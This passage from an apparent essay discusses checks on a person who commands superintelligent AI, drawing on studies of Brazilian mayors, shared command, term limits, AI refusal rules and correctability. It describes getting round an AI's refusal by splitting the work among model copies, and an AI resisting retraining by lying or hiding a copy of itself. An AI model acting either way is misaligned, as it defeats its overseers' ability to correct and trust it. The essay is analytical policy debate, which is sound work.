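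It also matters whether leaders have to justify how they make decisions or only answer for the results. Pitesa and Thau (2013), in *Masters of the universe*, studied people who invested other people's money and so didn't bear the losses. Power made them more self-serving, but having to justify how they made their decisions reduced this effect. Answering only for results may be less useful, or even harmful, because a leader can get good results by treating people badly. Brady, in *Perilous and unaccountable*, reports 13 studies in which dominant people were more willing to take risks at others' expense, because they cared more about results than about how they got them.

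### Mayors who wanted another term

Brazilian mayors can serve only two terms in a row, so a second-term mayor can't seek re-election. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. In Itapetinga, the auditors found that the town had announced contracts for school lunches only an hour before the deadline, and that only a firm owned by the mayor's brother had bid in time.

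Ferraz and Finan (2010), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used audits of 496 municipalities to compare first-term and second-term mayors. First-term mayors stole a 27% smaller share of the money. On average, a second-term mayor stole about $55,000 more.

Ferraz and Finan can't rule out that the extra years in office had corrupted the second-term mayors, but the gap remained when they compared mayors with equal political experience. It also remained when they compared towns where the sitting mayor had barely won the last election with towns where he had barely lost. There was little gap in towns with a public prosecutor or local media, which is hard to explain if time in office had simply changed the mayors' characters.

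The effect of elections now looks smaller than it first did. Dahis, Mattsson and Sales (2025), in *Reelection Incentives and Corruption*, used a language model to read 2,197 audits from 2003 to 2015. Auditors were 4.7 percentage points less likely to find any corruption under a first-term mayor, but the study's other two measures of corruption showed no clear difference. The effect almost disappeared between 2005 and 2012, then returned. Dahis and colleagues think prosecutions probably explain part of this. Mayors elected in 2004 and 2008 were more likely to face prosecution than those elected in 2000 or 2012, and the threat of prosecution restrains mayors in either term.

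Voters can't punish corruption they don't know about. J-PAL's *Politicians, Publicly-Released Audits of Corruption, and Electoral Outcomes in Brazil* reports that when an audit came out before an election, each extra violation cut the mayor's chance of re-election by 7 percentage points. Where no audit had come out, corrupt mayors did about as well as honest ones.

Ferraz and Finan explain the mayors' behaviour with a simple model. A dishonest mayor holds back in his first term if

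*r ≤ δ(μ + E)*

Here *r* is what he could steal now, *μ* is what he expects to steal in a second term, *E* is how much he enjoys being mayor, and *δ* is a number below 1 that discounts the second term because it comes later. If *μ* is 80, *E* is 40 and *δ* is 0.9, he will not steal now if *r* is 108 or less. In his second term he has no election to win, so he steals whatever he can.

In the model, a good record is also weak evidence of honesty. Suppose half of all mayors are honest, and 80% of the dishonest ones behave well in their first term. Then the share of honest mayors among those who behave well in that term is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), or about 56%. People choosing a commander would have the same difficulty, because every candidate's record comes from a time when somebody could punish him.

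Checks on power such as audits, elections and policing work only if someone can question, expose, dismiss or prosecute the person in power. A person who commands superintelligent AI could have it lock out the auditors, cancel the election and guard him from the police, so proposals for restraining him have to rely on something else.

### A promise never to seize power

Yudkowsky advises against cheating one's way to power, even for the good of the tribe. As a personal rule, this has some advantages over a promise to use power well. It applies before a person has power, when friends and colleagues can still hold them to it. It also doesn't require good judgement at the moment of temptation, because the person has already decided that no argument for seizing power is good enough.

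But the rule stops only the people who follow it, which leaves the position open to those who don't. It also doesn't cover someone who gains command lawfully, such as the head of a company whose AI gradually becomes superintelligent. That person would need a different rule that required them to give up power they already held. Washington gave up power, but he held far less than a person commanding superintelligent AI would.

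### Several commanders instead of one

A law or a treaty could divide command among several people, so that the AI acts only when enough of them agree. Suppose there are five, and each has a 20% chance of becoming a tyrant, independently of the others. The table shows the chance that the tyrants could give orders by themselves, and the chance that they could block everyone else's orders.

| Commanders who must agree | Tyrants can give orders | Tyrants can block orders |
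|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 6% | 6% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 67% |

Requiring three looks like a good compromise, but the real risk is probably higher than 6% because five founders of the same company may share blind spots, and one may bribe or threaten the others. Augustus began as one of three rulers, then pushed one partner aside and defeated the other.

Dividing command also does less for everyone outside the group. The five might watch each other closely and still agree to keep nearly everything for themselves. In Bueno de Mesquita's terms, they would be a winning coalition of five, and rewarding each other would take far fewer resources than providing anything for the public.

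The arrangement also depends on the AI refusing an order that only two of the five support. If one commander could secretly get an engineer to make the AI obey him alone, he would have sole command.

### A date on which command ends

Fixed terms depend on refusal in the same way. A president who loses an election leaves office partly because soldiers and officials stop taking his orders when his term ends. An AI that served the office instead of the person could refuse his orders more reliably than generals, whom a president can bribe or frighten.

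If the commander expected to become an ordinary citizen again, he would have a selfish reason to leave ordinary citizens with rights and a decent income. He would also have less time to grow arrogant, if long rule has that effect. But the Brazilian mayors suggest a drawback, since a commander in his last term would have no hope of another to restrain him. Even in a short term, he could do something that no successor could undo.

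A person who commands superintelligent AI might also fear what his successor would do to him. A promise of immunity could make him more willing to step down, but it would remove another reason to behave well while he was in charge.

### An AI that won't help

Designers could also build AI that refuses to help anyone take or keep power unlawfully, whoever gives the order. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave, includes such a rule. Because AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation rulers have needed, Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

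*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay on the California Law Review's website, quotes the rule, which applies "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". Askell and colleagues don't want Claude to treat every attempt to gain power as suspect, since businesses and politicians often seek power legitimately. They suggest considering whether the method is fair, whether the power is still subject to courts, elections or other checks, and whether the people involved act openly.

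A commander could try to avoid a refusal by dividing the work among copies of the AI. He might ask one to map the capital's power supply, another to plan police shifts and a third to draft an emergency law. Human helpers can miss the larger plan too, but they may work it out by talking to each other. Copies of one model are also likely to respond to the same order in the same way, so if one copy accepts a wording, the others may too.

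The rule covers only some AI. In late 2026, *Claude's Constitution* applied to Anthropic's main general-use models. Anthropic acknowledges that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the document, and that Claude may not always behave as the company intends. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi points out that Anthropic hasn't stated who is in charge of changing the document or who must approve changes. A commander who headed the company might be able to rewrite the rule before giving an order that would break it.

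Microsoft puts more emphasis on control. Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (September 2026) ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. The code requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, describes it as a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The company means it to guide development from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026).

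Human control is a sensible priority if the main danger is a machine with bad goals. It may also protect people from the AI's commander if several institutions can each stop the system. But if only he can give it orders or shut it down, a perfectly controllable AI would do whatever he ordered.

### When the commander retrains the AI

If a commander orders his AI to arrest the country's judges and it refuses, he can tell his engineers to retrain it until it agrees. The AI could stop them only by resisting, perhaps by lying during the retraining or hiding a copy of itself. But an AI with terrible values could resist correction the same way, and safety researchers are trying to prevent that.

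Askell and colleagues choose to keep AI correctable. They would want Claude to stop helping Anthropic if the company did something terribly wrong, but even then they would not want it to deceive people, sabotage their work, or resist retraining or shutdown.

A refusal of this kind mainly delays the commander. While the engineers retrain the AI, some of them may resign or tell a journalist, and a court may step in. The delay could be very valuable early in a seizure of power. It would help much less once the commander had loyal engineers or other AI systems to do the retraining, and nobody outside could stop him.

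### Moral AI or obedient AI?

An AI that nobody could retrain would be a much stronger check, but then everyone would have to trust its values. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Anthropic's own research shows how little people can see of Claude's inner values. Good behaviour in tests may not show what an AI would do during a real coup.

An AI could also help plotters by mistake. If they attacked an elected government, the government might need emergency powers to survive. An AI that mistook the use of those powers for a power grab and refused to cooperate could let the plotters win.

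Wei Dai discussed this choice online with another writer, who ranked three possible futures. The writer most preferred one in which power is spread fairly evenly among people, followed by one in which moral AI controls a good part of the future. Last was one in which obedient AI merges with governments, companies and rich individuals. The writer thought power would corrupt the people in charge, while a moral AI would try to protect people from such changes. The writer also thought the risk of a technical mistake was about equal for moral and obedient AI.

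Dai was unsure about the whole ranking. He thought the other writer worried too much about power corrupting people and too little about other human weaknesses, such as poor strategy and collective madness driven by AI-powered propaganda. A few powerful people, he thought, might be somewhat more rational than the public, and fewer parties would have to agree if they needed to stop a dangerous race.

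He also pointed out that a moral AI would have to be good at philosophy, because it would face unsettled moral questions. Building such an AI seems hard, whereas at least some humans have made philosophical progress and might continue to with the help of obedient AI. The other writer replied that obedient AI would need many of the same abilities. It would have to help its users think without manipulating them, and manipulation is hard to define when one side is vastly more persuasive.

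A third participant was more worried about moral AI. Developers might train a chatbot never to write erotica, and a superintelligent successor might conclude that sex itself is immoral and alter people so they no longer want it. People could stop this if the AI accepted correction. The participant thought it easier to teach an AI not to interfere with its own retraining than to teach it everything that is good, because doing nothing is harder to get wrong.

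That is a strong argument for keeping AI correctable while many people can take part in correcting it. The argument is much weaker once one person has the sole right to correct the AI, because he can also remove its objections to anything he wants to do. An AI that only refuses to help with tyranny doesn't need to be as wise as one that governs, because it only has to recognise a power grab, which is sometimes hard, rather than decide how everyone should live.

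### Asking what people would want in safer conditions

In 2018 Dai proposed a *hybrid approach* that tries to avoid relying on either a powerful person's wishes or values written by engineers. He imagined a whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain. The simulated person would live with others like them in a familiar, friendly virtual world, where nobody could manipulate them and they had no sudden power to cope with. An AI could take its ultimate goal from what a group of these people would want after careful reflection.

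Running such a simulation would probably take far too much computing power, at least at first. So the designers would give the AI a hint that it can estimate what the imagined group would want by learning from real people. It would start out behaving much like any AI that learns from its users. But if those users later became corrupt, the AI might by then be capable enough to work out what the group would want without relying on them.

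For example, suppose a commander has always treated a province decently, then grows angry with it and orders the AI to cut off its water. A purely obedient AI would comply, but a hybrid AI might conclude that people living safely among friends would never want this, and treat the order as a sign that its commander was no longer a good guide.

One commenter would often rather trust real people in a situation than idealised people judging it from a distance. Someone who has never been thirsty may not take a drought seriously enough. Another commenter replied that the idealised people could choose any experience they thought would improve their judgement. But they might reasonably decline the painful ones, even when those would teach them the most.

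The people in the simulation might realise that they were probably simulated and start acting differently. Dai himself has suggested that they might look after their own interests instead of those of the real people they were supposed to represent.

Somebody would also have to choose whom to idealise. A group drawn from one religion or one company might still disagree with everyone else after centuries of calm reflection. The AI's ultimate goal would no longer be to obey the commander, so he would have to accept this limit in advance or others would have to impose it on him. Either would be much easier before he took command.
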